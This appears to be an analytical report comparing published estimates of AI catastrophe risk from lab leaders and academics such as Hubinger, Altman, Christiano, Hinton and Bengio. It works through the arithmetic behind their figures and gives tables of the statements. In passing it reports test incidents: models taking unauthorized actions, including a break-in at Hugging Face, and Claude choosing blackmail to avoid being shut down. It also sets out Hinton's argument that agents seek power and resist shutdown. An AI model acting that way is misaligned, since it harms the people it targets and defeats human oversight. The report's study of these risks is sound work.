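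Coxon and Hubinger used similar words for different periods. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves about four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. Hubinger agreed that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030 or so, which commits him only to a probability above zero. His figure of more than 10% covers a period more than twice as long. A headline giving a 10% chance of extinction "this decade" would combine Coxon's period with Hubinger's number.

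Hubinger later clarified, in a statement quoted by Fox Business, that he thought "the risk from present models is low", as Anthropic had written in its latest Risk Report on the dangers of its own models. He was worried about superintelligence arising from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He said Anthropic had already reported that this was happening faster than it had expected.

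### How a low present risk fits with more than 10%

Hubinger's two statements are about different systems at different times, so one does not retract the other. Similarly, a doctor can tell a 30-year-old smoker that lung cancer this year is very unlikely but that the lifetime risk is more than 10% if they keep smoking, because nearly all of the danger lies in later years.

The same reasoning shows what Hubinger must believe about superintelligence. Write E for human extinction caused by AI within the decade, and S for the arrival of superintelligence in that time. If almost all the risk comes through superintelligence, then:

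P(E) ≈ P(E if S) × P(S)

Hubinger puts P(E) above 10%, so his P(E if S), the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone by 2036 if it arrived by then, must be above 10% divided by P(S). That means above 10% if he is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2036, above 20% if he thinks its arrival is 50% likely, and above 40% if he thinks it is 25% likely.

Present models have arguably already done serious harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that models they were testing took unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Marks cited such break-ins as a reason for concern. But breaking into a company's servers is far from being able to kill everyone, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded, according to Axios, that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The incidents are better evidence about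 future risk, because they suggest that developers cannot yet reliably control their models, which would be much more dangerous if the models were far more capable.

Nolan compared Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly severe. Hubinger's number is close to that, but it is a minimum, covers only ten years and counts only outcomes in which everyone dies. A researcher who gave 10% in the survey could put most of that probability on outcomes that people survive, and would then be much less worried than Hubinger.

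### Whether Anthropic has a figure of its own

Fox Business asked Anthropic for comment on Hubinger's post, but its story includes no reply from the company. Axios used older figures from Anthropic's leadership that week, citing Amodei's 10–25% in one article and his 25% from the 2025 summit in another. The closest thing to a company estimate in the exchange is the "low" that Hubinger took from the Risk Report, and it applies only to present models.

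Nolan points out that before selling shares to the public, Anthropic would have to disclose its risks, perhaps including existential ones, in a prospectus. Unlike Hubinger's post, the prospectus would be an official company statement, but Anthropic could describe a risk in it without giving its probability.

Amodei's figure can't be attributed to the other founders either. Jack Clark was on stage with him at the summit and explained how researchers study a model's inner workings to find out what motivates it, but it was Amodei who gave the 25% answer. Quoting a probability from Clark, or from co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, requires a statement by that person.

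At least one co-founder has given a lower number. In July 2025 Benjamin Mann put the risk at 0–10%. This is more sensibly read as "at most 10%", because a probability of zero would mean that a catastrophe was impossible and that no evidence could make it more likely.

Mann and Hubinger probably disagree about the risk. Different definitions of doom don't easily explain the gap between their estimates, because Hubinger's is higher even though it covers only extinction. They could still agree if Mann had a period much shorter than ten years in mind, or if he became more worried in the fourteen months between the statements. Amodei's 10–25% is compatible with Hubinger's figure, since it covers more kinds of disaster, but it overlaps with Mann's range only at 10%.

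### Jan Leike's 10–90%

Jan Leike now works at Anthropic, but he gave his range of 10–90% in 2023, while leading alignment research at OpenAI. It is part of the record of what OpenAI's staff thought, and should be dated if it is listed with current Anthropic estimates.

Leike's wide range mostly shows that he thought people were wrong to put the risk as low as 1% or as high as 99%. Reporting the midpoint, 50%, as his estimate would attribute to him a best guess that he chose not to give. The range may reflect his uncertainty about how hard alignment is, or how much the outcome depends on what people do. Research could settle how hard alignment is, but uncertainty about what people will do would remain until they had acted.

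Mann's range of 0 to 10% is narrower than Leike's 10 to 90% in percentage points, but it may be wider in odds. Leike's odds run from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If Mann's "0" means something like 0.1%, his odds run from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. His range would then include both one chance in a thousand and one in ten, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

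A wide range is still useful when one end of it is enough to settle a decision. Someone who thinks a 10% risk would justify strict regulation doesn't need to know where in Leike's range the truth lies. Axios observes that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a warning about a plane. The outsiders' reaction is reasonable, because if a researcher really holds a credence of 10%, the risk is no smaller when that number comes from uncertainty.

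### The main statements on record

The table applies the recording procedure to the statements by Amodei and Hubinger.

| Detail | Amodei, 2023 | Amodei, 2025 | Amodei, 2026 | Hubinger, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Not part of the quotation | His "(p)doom number"; in another version, the probability that AI "ends in disaster" | Whether something Anthropic built might cause the collapse to which he had given 10–25% | None; he was replying to Coxon's post |
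| **Exact words** | "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | "25% is too high" | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" |
| **Event** | Disaster on the scale of civilization | Things going very badly; probably includes misuse and job losses | "Civilizational collapse", in the interviewer's words | AI kills all humans |
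| **Horizon** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Ten years, to September 2036 |
| **Condition** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; he attributed the risk to the technology and to competition | Not stated |
| **Form** | Range | Single value | Interviewer's range, which he did not dispute | Lower bound |
| **Date** | 2023, by October | 17 September 2025 | Interview 30 April, release 10 June | 8 September |
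| **Occasion** | Podcast | Axios summit, on stage | Bloomberg documentary | Post on X |
| **Speaking for an employer** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No; "I personally" |

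## Statements by leaders and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but unlike Amodei, neither gives a percentage when interviewers ask for one. Most of the probability estimates associated with OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from researchers who used to work there or who now oversee the work without being on staff.

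### Altman's answers from 2015 to 2026

Altman first wrote about the danger before he co-founded OpenAI. In February 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human.

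Like Legg's "number 1 risk for this century", this is a ranking, not a probability. If someone gives such a virus a 10% chance of appearing, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everybody if it does, the risk of extinction from it is 1 in 100,000. If the same person gives superhuman AI a 1% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of killing everybody if it does, that risk is 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times greater but still only 0.1%. Altman didn't give a figure, but he probably had a much higher one in mind, because he thought superhuman AI very likely to arrive eventually and wrote that surviving it "may not be possible".

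A few months later, in an interview at an Airbnb conference, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. A Wikipedia editor later turned this remark into ">50%". CNN dated Altman's comment to the autumn, apparently wrongly, since *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quoted it on 6 June. Shin (2023), writing in Fortune, thinks Altman was at least partly joking. But he was serious about the subject, and said in the same interview that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

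In a 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, also quoted by Shin, Altman described the worst case as "lights out" for humanity, which doesn't imply that he thought it likely. That November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." He presumably put the probability of extinction below 50%, but that is a loose upper limit.

In October 2025 Altman said the risk was above zero and "big enough to take seriously" on a podcast hosted by Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer (MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*).

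Sam Altman gave his most informative answer on 30 July 2026, when a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked him on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said "very low" but refused to give a number or a range. He said that anyone willing to name an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. The question was clearly about extinction, and the answer limits how high his estimate could be, although "very low" could mean 3% to one listener and one in a million to another.

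A probability can be both "very low" and "big enough to take seriously". A 1% chance is low by most standards, but with eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

Altman sounded more worried in September 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing. On 2 September he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", but he also said "I don't want to go too doomer here" and that AI development had so far gone better than people expected (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). On 11 September he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would pause or stop development if necessary (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He then posted on X that AI progress could go "very badly"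 if humans lost control of AI or if one person, company or country used it to gain enormous power. The post contains no probability (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*).

These remarks don't show that Altman had abandoned his "very low" estimate in the six weeks since July, because the TMZ reporter had asked only about extinction, and people might survive both of the disasters in the X post. Altman could consistently put extinction at 1%, for example, and the two disasters together at 20%.

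### Why Hassabis and Ibrahim refuse to give a percentage

On a podcast in February 2024, Hassabis put the risk above zero and called it "worth researching really carefully". He discussed it again with Mike Allen of Axios in December 2025. According to TeamDay's summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he called the risk "non-zero", dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", and said that if the risk is non-zero, people must put significant resources and attention into it. Summaries often tidy up what people say, so the December quotations are worth checking against the recording before reuse.

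Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave a similar answer in August 2026. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, she said it was "not zero" and that anything beyond that was "just me guessing". Ibrahim had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction (Royle, 2026, *The odds of AI wiping out the human race are 'not zero'*).

Hassabis and Ibrahim are right that nobody knows the risk, but they could still give a percentage. It would express how likely they think a catastrophe is, not a measured frequency, and a wide range would show how unsure they are. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, did roughly this in 2011 with "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

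Hassabis also forecasts other things that have never happened. In the same conversation, according to TeamDay, he expected AGI in five to ten years and thought it would need one or two more major breakthroughs. For AGI he can extrapolate from decades of AI progress, while there are no past catastrophes of this kind to extrapolate from, but that seems to me a reason to give a wider range for catastrophe rather than none. Ibrahim is more consistent. When Fortune asked her about Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, she said that nobody can really predict what the future will look like.

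A better, practical reason to refuse to give a number is that journalists and list-makers often repeat it without the speaker's doubts. If Hassabis said "somewhere between 1% and 50%", many people would probably read the next day that the head of Google DeepMind saw up to a 50% chance of doom.

### What "non-zero" tells a listener

Taken literally, "non-zero" rules out only a probability of exactly 0%. Almost everything passes that test, including a large asteroid hitting London tomorrow.

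In conversation, "non-zero" suggests more than its literal meaning. If a flight attendant announced that the chance of a wing falling off was "non-zero", passengers would be alarmed, even though this is true of every flight, because they would assume the attendant had a reason to mention it. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference an *implicature*. Listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. When Hassabis calls the risk from AI non-zero, listeners can reasonably infer that he thinks it is large enough to matter.

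When Hassabis and Ibrahim call the risk "non-zero", we can't infer that they think it is small. The word would normally suggest this, since a surgeon who thought a patient 60% likely to die would hardly describe the risk that way. But the inference fails when speakers have another reason for saying so little, and both said that any number would be a guess. An executive who thought the risk was large would also have obvious commercial reasons not to say so.

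The lower limit is weak too, even with Hassabis's remark that the risk deserves significant resources. Suppose a £1 billion research programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and we value each of eight billion lives at £1 million. If P is the probability of extinction, the programme is worth its cost when:

0.1 × P × 8 billion × £1 million > £1 billion

This is true whenever P is above about 1 in 800,000, so Hassabis could think the risk is 1 in 100,000 and still sincerely want to spend heavily on reducing it.

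When someone describes the risk as "non-zero", it is better to leave the number blank in a table and quote the words than to enter a small number. Suppose three researchers say 10%, 20% and 30%, and a fourth says "non-zero". If we enter the fourth answer as 0%, the average is 15%. But the fourth researcher's real credence could be anything above zero, so the true average could be anywhere from just over 15% to 40%. The error is worse if we average by multiplying the odds together and taking a root, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. Even ">0%", which is accurate, tends to end up at the bottom of a sorted list, beside answers from people who think the risk is negligible.

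### Christiano's estimates in 2023

Paul Christiano has given much more detailed estimates than Altman or Hassabis. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and was head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

In April 2023, after leaving OpenAI, Christiano said on the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). In a blog post that month, *My views on "doom"*, he split this into separate events, giving 50% to an irreversibly damaged future, 20% to an AI takeover, and about 20% to most people dying within ten years of powerful AI. Some lists describe the last event as "human extinction", which is narrower.

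These events can overlap, since an AI takeover could kill most people. The probability of either mass death or takeover is therefore between 20%, if they overlap completely, and 40%, if they don't overlap at all. Assuming that both count as irreversible damage, Christiano was giving another 10 to 30 percentage points to futures ruined in some other way, such as by a permanent dictatorship. He evidently used "doom" in speech to mean the broadest of the three events.

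### Which OpenAI body Christiano joined

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 in an oversight role that news outlets described differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he joined OpenAI's "nonprofit safety team".

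The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano had joined its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. It is misleading to say that he joined OpenAI's safety team, because he does not work for the company.

On 9 September, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He worried that AI systems would soon take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly, which he thought could take from several months to several years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable.

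"Meaningful" is as vague as "non-zero", but he was more specific in another sentence he wrote that day. If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and then most people could die, as Axios reported. Expecting something normally means thinking it more than 50% likely. That probability is for losing control, not for dying, and it is conditional on building superintelligence without better alignment.

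### Christiano's estimates in November 2026

Two months later, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his unusually clear definition. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. If companies develop AI as fast as possible, he said, the chance of this is "something like a coin flip". He hoped that governments would lower the actual risk by slowing development, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high.

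Christiano also told the audience that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Gibbs (2026) put the remark in a headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, and Wells went further with the subheading "AI will probably kill most of us". But the most likely cause of death need not be a probable one. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths. Write p for a person's chance of dying in an AI accident. Assuming that cancer keeps its share of all other deaths, AI is the likelier cause when:

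p > 0.25 × (1 − p)

This gives p > 0.20, so Christiano's remark implies a probability of only about 20% or more over a typical listener's lifetime. The subheading's claim would require more than 50%.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, also quotes Christiano giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment will stop people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. Including collateral damage makes this a broad category, which would cover rogue AI systems shutting down the power grid for months even if people regained control. Wilkins says the coin flip applies to "the next year or so", but Christiano had said three years.

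On 16 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano how likely a takeover was in the next 6–12 months. Christiano said it was looking "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down significantly. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

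Constantin (2026) reported Christiano's statement in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The title is a fair summary, but firmer than what he said. The midpoint between 1% and 10%, measured by ratios, is about 3%, so someone who thought the risk was 5% could say the same thing. Constantin makes clear that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

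Christiano's figures are consistent because they cover different events and conditions. The 20% covers serious disruption as well as takeover, so it should be higher than the 10%. The 50% "coin flip" figure is for the fastest possible development. If the risk were spread evenly over the three years, a total of 50% would mean about 21% each year, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5. Christiano said much of the risk lies beyond the first year, so his first-year figure for full-speed development should be somewhat below 21%, which fits "significantly more than" 10%.

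His answers to Patel also imply that, if superintelligence arrives within a year, the chance of a takeover in that year is more than about 30% (0.10 ÷ 0.33). This assumes that nobody slows down and that almost any takeover within the year would come through superintelligence.

Christiano's estimates of takeover, 20% in 2023 and 50% in 2026, aren't directly comparable, because the 50% assumes the fastest development and the 20% included the possibility that people would be more careful. His 2026 estimate for the next twelve months is better evidence that he became more worried, since it was roughly half of the 20% or so he had given in 2023 to a takeover with no deadline. According to Constantin, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In December 2026, the best-known public list of p(doom) values still gave only his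 50% from 2023.

### Irving and other researchers

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both labs, said in October 2026 that his 50% chance of doom if someone creates superintelligence reflected his personal uncertainty. People say 50% for different reasons. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. After ten heads in a row, the first would hardly change their mind, but the second might suspect a trick coin. Irving's wording suggests that he is more like the second person, in which case new evidence about alignment could move his estimate a long way in either direction.

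Other people with past ties to OpenAI have given figures. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days in November 2023, has said 5–50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said 70–80% in April 2025. These figures are poor evidence of what current staff believe, because some researchers leave because they are worried, and people who have left can speak more freely. Jan Leike is an exception, since he gave his 10–90% while he still worked at OpenAI.

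Current senior staff have often been less specific. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a memo in September 2026 that predicted "sovereign agents", AI systems with no human owner that nobody could simply switch off. The memo, which Axios quoted, describes a loss of control over some systems, but Ball did not say how likely he thought an AI takeover was. Neither Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nor Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was in the best-known public list of AI catastrophe estimates in December 2026, but their absence is not evidence that they think the risk is low.

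### Records of the main statements

| Detail | Altman, July 2026 | Hassabis, 2025 | Ibrahim, 2026 | Christiano, lecture | Christiano, podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | The percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity | Not part of the quotation | Not part of the quotation | None; he was giving a lecture | How likely a takeover is within 6–12 months |
| **Exact words** | "very low" | "non-zero" | "It's not zero" | "something like a coin flip" | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" |
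| **Event** | Human extinction | Not stated | Human extinction, in Fortune's words | AI takeover, which he defined | AI takeover |
| **Horizon** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Three years | One year |
| **Condition** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Companies develop AI as fast as possible | None; higher if developers take no precautions |
| **Form** | Upper limit in words | Excludes only 0% | Excludes only 0% | Approximate value | Comparison of two values |
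| **Date** | 30 July 2026 | December 2025 | Published 6 August 2026 | 9 or 10 November 2026 | Published 16 November 2026 |
| **Occasion** | A reporter's question on Capitol Hill | Interview with Axios | Interview with Fortune | Hinton Lectures, Toronto | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| **Speaking for an employer** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No; "private citizen" |

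## Statements by Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and other academics

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. They disagree about whether that technology could kill everyone. Public lists attribute a probability of 10–20% to Hinton, 20% to Bengio and less than 0.01% to LeCun. But Hinton has used the same range for several different events. Bengio's figure dates from 2023, and he now says the probability is unknown. LeCun may never have stated the figure attributed to him.

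### Hinton's figures by event and period

Nolan reports in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak openly about the dangers of AI. Hinton is now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. His main estimates since leaving Google cover different events and periods.

| Date | Event | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2024** | "The existential threat" | Not stated | More than 50% on his own reasoning; 10–20% after allowing for other people's views |
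| **December 2024** | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| **2025, on CBS** | AI takeover | Not stated | 10–20% |
| **July 2025** | Catastrophe, then the death of everyone | 20 years | 20%, in the interviewer's words |
| **September 2026** | Human extinction | Ten years, from the statement he was asked about | 10% |
| **October 2026** | Human extinction | The coming decades | 10–20% |

The gap between the two figures Hinton gave at METR in June 2024 roughly suggests what he thinks other people believe. Suppose his own view was 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and he gave it the same weight as everyone else's view combined. If we average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, we get 10–20% only if the others' view was between about 1% and 6%. That range includes the 5% that the typical AI researcher gave in a 2023 survey. Hinton didn't describe any such calculation, but his two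 figures are consistent with one.

Quoting only one of the two figures can make Hinton sound much more or much less worried than he is. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill us all, has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* that quotes him as saying the risk is "more than 50 percent" but leaves out the 10–20% that followed. A journalist who quotes only the 10–20% leaves out the much higher number that Hinton reaches by his own reasoning.

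In December 2024, The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported that Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. He had given METR the same range in June, so despite the headline, he had not become more worried since the summer. The 30-year estimate reportedly assumed that governments would not regulate AI strongly.

On CBS the following year, Hinton put the chance of AI systems taking over at 10–20%, and called the figure a "wild guess". Taken literally, the CBS and Guardian figures make a takeover about as likely as extinction. That would make sense if Hinton thought nearly every takeover would kill everyone and AI would hardly ever cause extinction any other way. It seems more likely that he has one rough number in mind for AI going disastrously wrong, and gives it however an interviewer words the question.

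In a July 2025 interview, the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether his public estimate was a 20% chance of a catastrophe for humanity within 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), adding that such numbers "are all just gut feelings". Hinton had compared AI to a tiger cub, so Thompson asked whether there was a 20% chance of the tiger eating its owner, and Hinton agreed. The transcript runs the two speakers together, but Hinton then seems to have clarified that he meant a 20% chance that the tiger "devours all of us". He therefore appears to have given the same probability, within a minute, for a catastrophe and for the death of everyone.

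### A shorter horizon in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the claim the next day, and he said that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported. A Chinese news site gives a fuller account in 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). According to this account, Hinton said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. The article wrongly credits Hubinger's figure to Jacob Coxon, who gave no probability.

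He also said that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 years away or less.

Hinton's estimate of the risk probably rose between 2024 and 2026, even though his figure went from 10–20% to 10%. The earlier figure covered thirty years, and the later one covers ten. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10–20% over thirty years would be only about 3–7% over ten. If Hinton had instead expected nearly all of the risk in the first ten years, his estimate would hardly have changed, but his remark about the shorter timescale makes an increase more likely.

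The next month, Hinton told the Guardian that he was back to a 10–20% chance of extinction in the coming decades. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang", 2026), Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into.

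Hinton would presumably have made the same point with 8% or 25%, since people would refuse to get into a car with either risk. His range is best quoted as a considered opinion that the risk is far too large to ignore, alongside one of his own caveats.

Hinton also told CBS that the chance of a takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that". Most experts probably would agree, but LeCun seems to put the risk far below 1%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put p(doom) at 99.99%.

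### Why Hinton expects AI systems to seek power

Hinton's main argument is that useful AI agents would try to gain power and to survive, even though nobody had asked them to. He told Thompson that to be useful, an agent has to be able to set itself smaller goals on the way to the one it was given, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America needs to get to an airport first. An agent with almost any goal will find that more power would help, and that it can't finish the job if somebody turns it off.

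Hinton made the same argument in September 2026, warning that an AI system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends any harm (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He added that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with human well-being.

His favourite evidence is a test in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. Anthropic ran this experiment on its own model, Claude, in scenarios it had designed to test the model's behaviour. The result shows that a model can choose blackmail without anyone training it to, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

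Hinton also thinks digital minds have an advantage over human minds because developers can run many copies of the same neural network, let each copy learn from different data, and then combine what they have learned. People have to pass on knowledge by talking and writing, which is far slower.

These arguments explain why a very capable agent might want power, but not why the chance of extinction should be 10–20% rather than 2% or 60%. To estimate that chance, we would also need to know how strongly real systems will pursue power, whether developers will notice in time, and whether a system that tried to take over would succeed. Hinton has offered no estimates of these, which is presumably why he calls his figure a gut feeling.

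### The arithmetic of Bengio's 20%

Bengio has at least said how he arrived at his figure. In July 2023, Australia's ABC News quoted him as saying, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." The article reported two of the estimates behind it: a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

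But multiplying these two estimates gives more than 20%:

0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 0.25

The article probably left out a third estimate. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 post on his website, Bengio proposed a formula based on four statements, all of which assume that governments make no major changes to regulation.

- **A:** Within ten years, we will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
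- **B:** If so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** If so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** If B or C happens, our existing defences will protect us.

Writing P(A) for the probability of A, and so on, his formula for the risk of catastrophe is:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

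The bracketed part is the probability that B or C happens, assuming neither makes the other more likely. The two estimates in the ABC article correspond to P(A) and this bracketed part. The article contains no estimate of P(D), the chance that our defences work.

For example, suppose P(A) and P(B) are both 50% and P(C) is 20%. The part in brackets is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%, which fits "greater than 50%". Without defences, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the defences have a one in three chance of holding, the risk falls to 0.3 × 2/3 = 20%, which is Bengio's figure.

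He may also have simply rounded down, since "around, like, 20 per cent" is imprecise. Or he may have averaged over several scenarios, as the FAQ recommends. Suppose he thought two scenarios equally likely. In one, superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and a 30% chance of being turned against us if it does. In the other, the chances are 20% and 80%. The averages are 50% and 55%, but the risk is 24% in the first scenario and 16% in the second, which averages to 20%. Averaging lowers the result like this only if AI is less dangerous when it is likely to come soon. The opposite seems more plausible, because people would have less time to prepare, and averaging would then push the result above 25%. I therefore think the missing estimate for defences is the more likely explanation.

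Bengio also wrote in the FAQ that catastrophes include severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as the deaths of a large fraction of humanity, so it would be a mistake to quote his 20% as a probability of extinction. If he used the formula, the figure also covers only AI that arrives within ten years and assumes that governments do little about it.

Bengio notes that letting only a thousandth as many people use superhuman AI would cut the risk by almost as large a factor. For example, if there were a 50% chance that at least one of a million users would cause a disaster, the chance with only a thousand equally risky users would be about 0.07%, roughly 700 times lower.

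### Bengio's later statements

By 2025, Bengio was usually talking about how much risk people should accept. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports him saying that extinction, or even the destruction of democracy, would be so disastrous that a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". Fortune first ran a version of that story in October 2025. Listing the 1% as his p(doom) would be a mistake, because it describes how much risk is acceptable, not how likely he thinks catastrophe is.

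In January 2026, Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). He gave no probability, so we can't tell whether his estimate of the risk of catastrophe had fallen, for example, from 20% to 5% or from 60% to 40%.

His reason was a design he calls Scientist AI, which he is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025. Companies train today's models to imitate people and then to please them. Bengio wants to train a model that has no goals of its own and estimates how likely statements are to be true. Other systems could then use it to check whether an action was likely to cause harm before carrying it out. He told Goldman he was "very confident" that it is possible to build AI without hidden goals.

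Bengio's overall estimate of the risk could have fallen much less than his enthusiasm for the new method suggests, because a safe design helps only if companies use it. Later in 2026, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that fierce competition makes it hard for the leading companies to pay attention to a different approach. He also thought that they were on track to let AI systems they couldn't trust design the next generation of AI, which he called the "most crazy, dangerous bet".

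In the same interview, Bengio said that nobody really knows the probability of catastrophe: "is it 1% or is it 90% or is it 0.1%?" He used this uncertainty to argue for caution. Someone who thought those three values equally likely would have an overall credence of about 30%, so his remark doesn't imply a low estimate. He also mentioned "a 10% chance" of AI becoming extremely capable in the coming years, but only as an example. Someone skimming the transcript could easily mistake that figure for a new p(doom).

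Journalists have misreported Bengio's views before. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he objects to a May 2023 BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, and says he never told anyone that.

Bengio's main tie outside his university is to LawZero. He said it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. Its backers include the Gates Foundation and two funders concerned with existential risk, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. LawZero depends on donors who take the danger seriously and think its method might work, so Bengio's warnings and his optimism could both help it raise money.

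### Where LeCun's "less than 0.01%" comes from

The best-known public list gives LeCun's p(doom) as "<0.01%" and cites an April 2024 article from the technology site TechRadar. The only support it offers is a comparison, "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". I have found no quotation of LeCun stating the percentage, so it looks like someone else converted his remark into a number.

The list's upper limit of 0.01% is also a poor translation of LeCun's asteroid comparison. An asteroid as big as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of an impact in any given century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%. If LeCun meant the next hundred years, his estimate is at least a hundred times lower than the list's limit. The chance of an impact reaches 0.01% only over a period of about 10,000 years.

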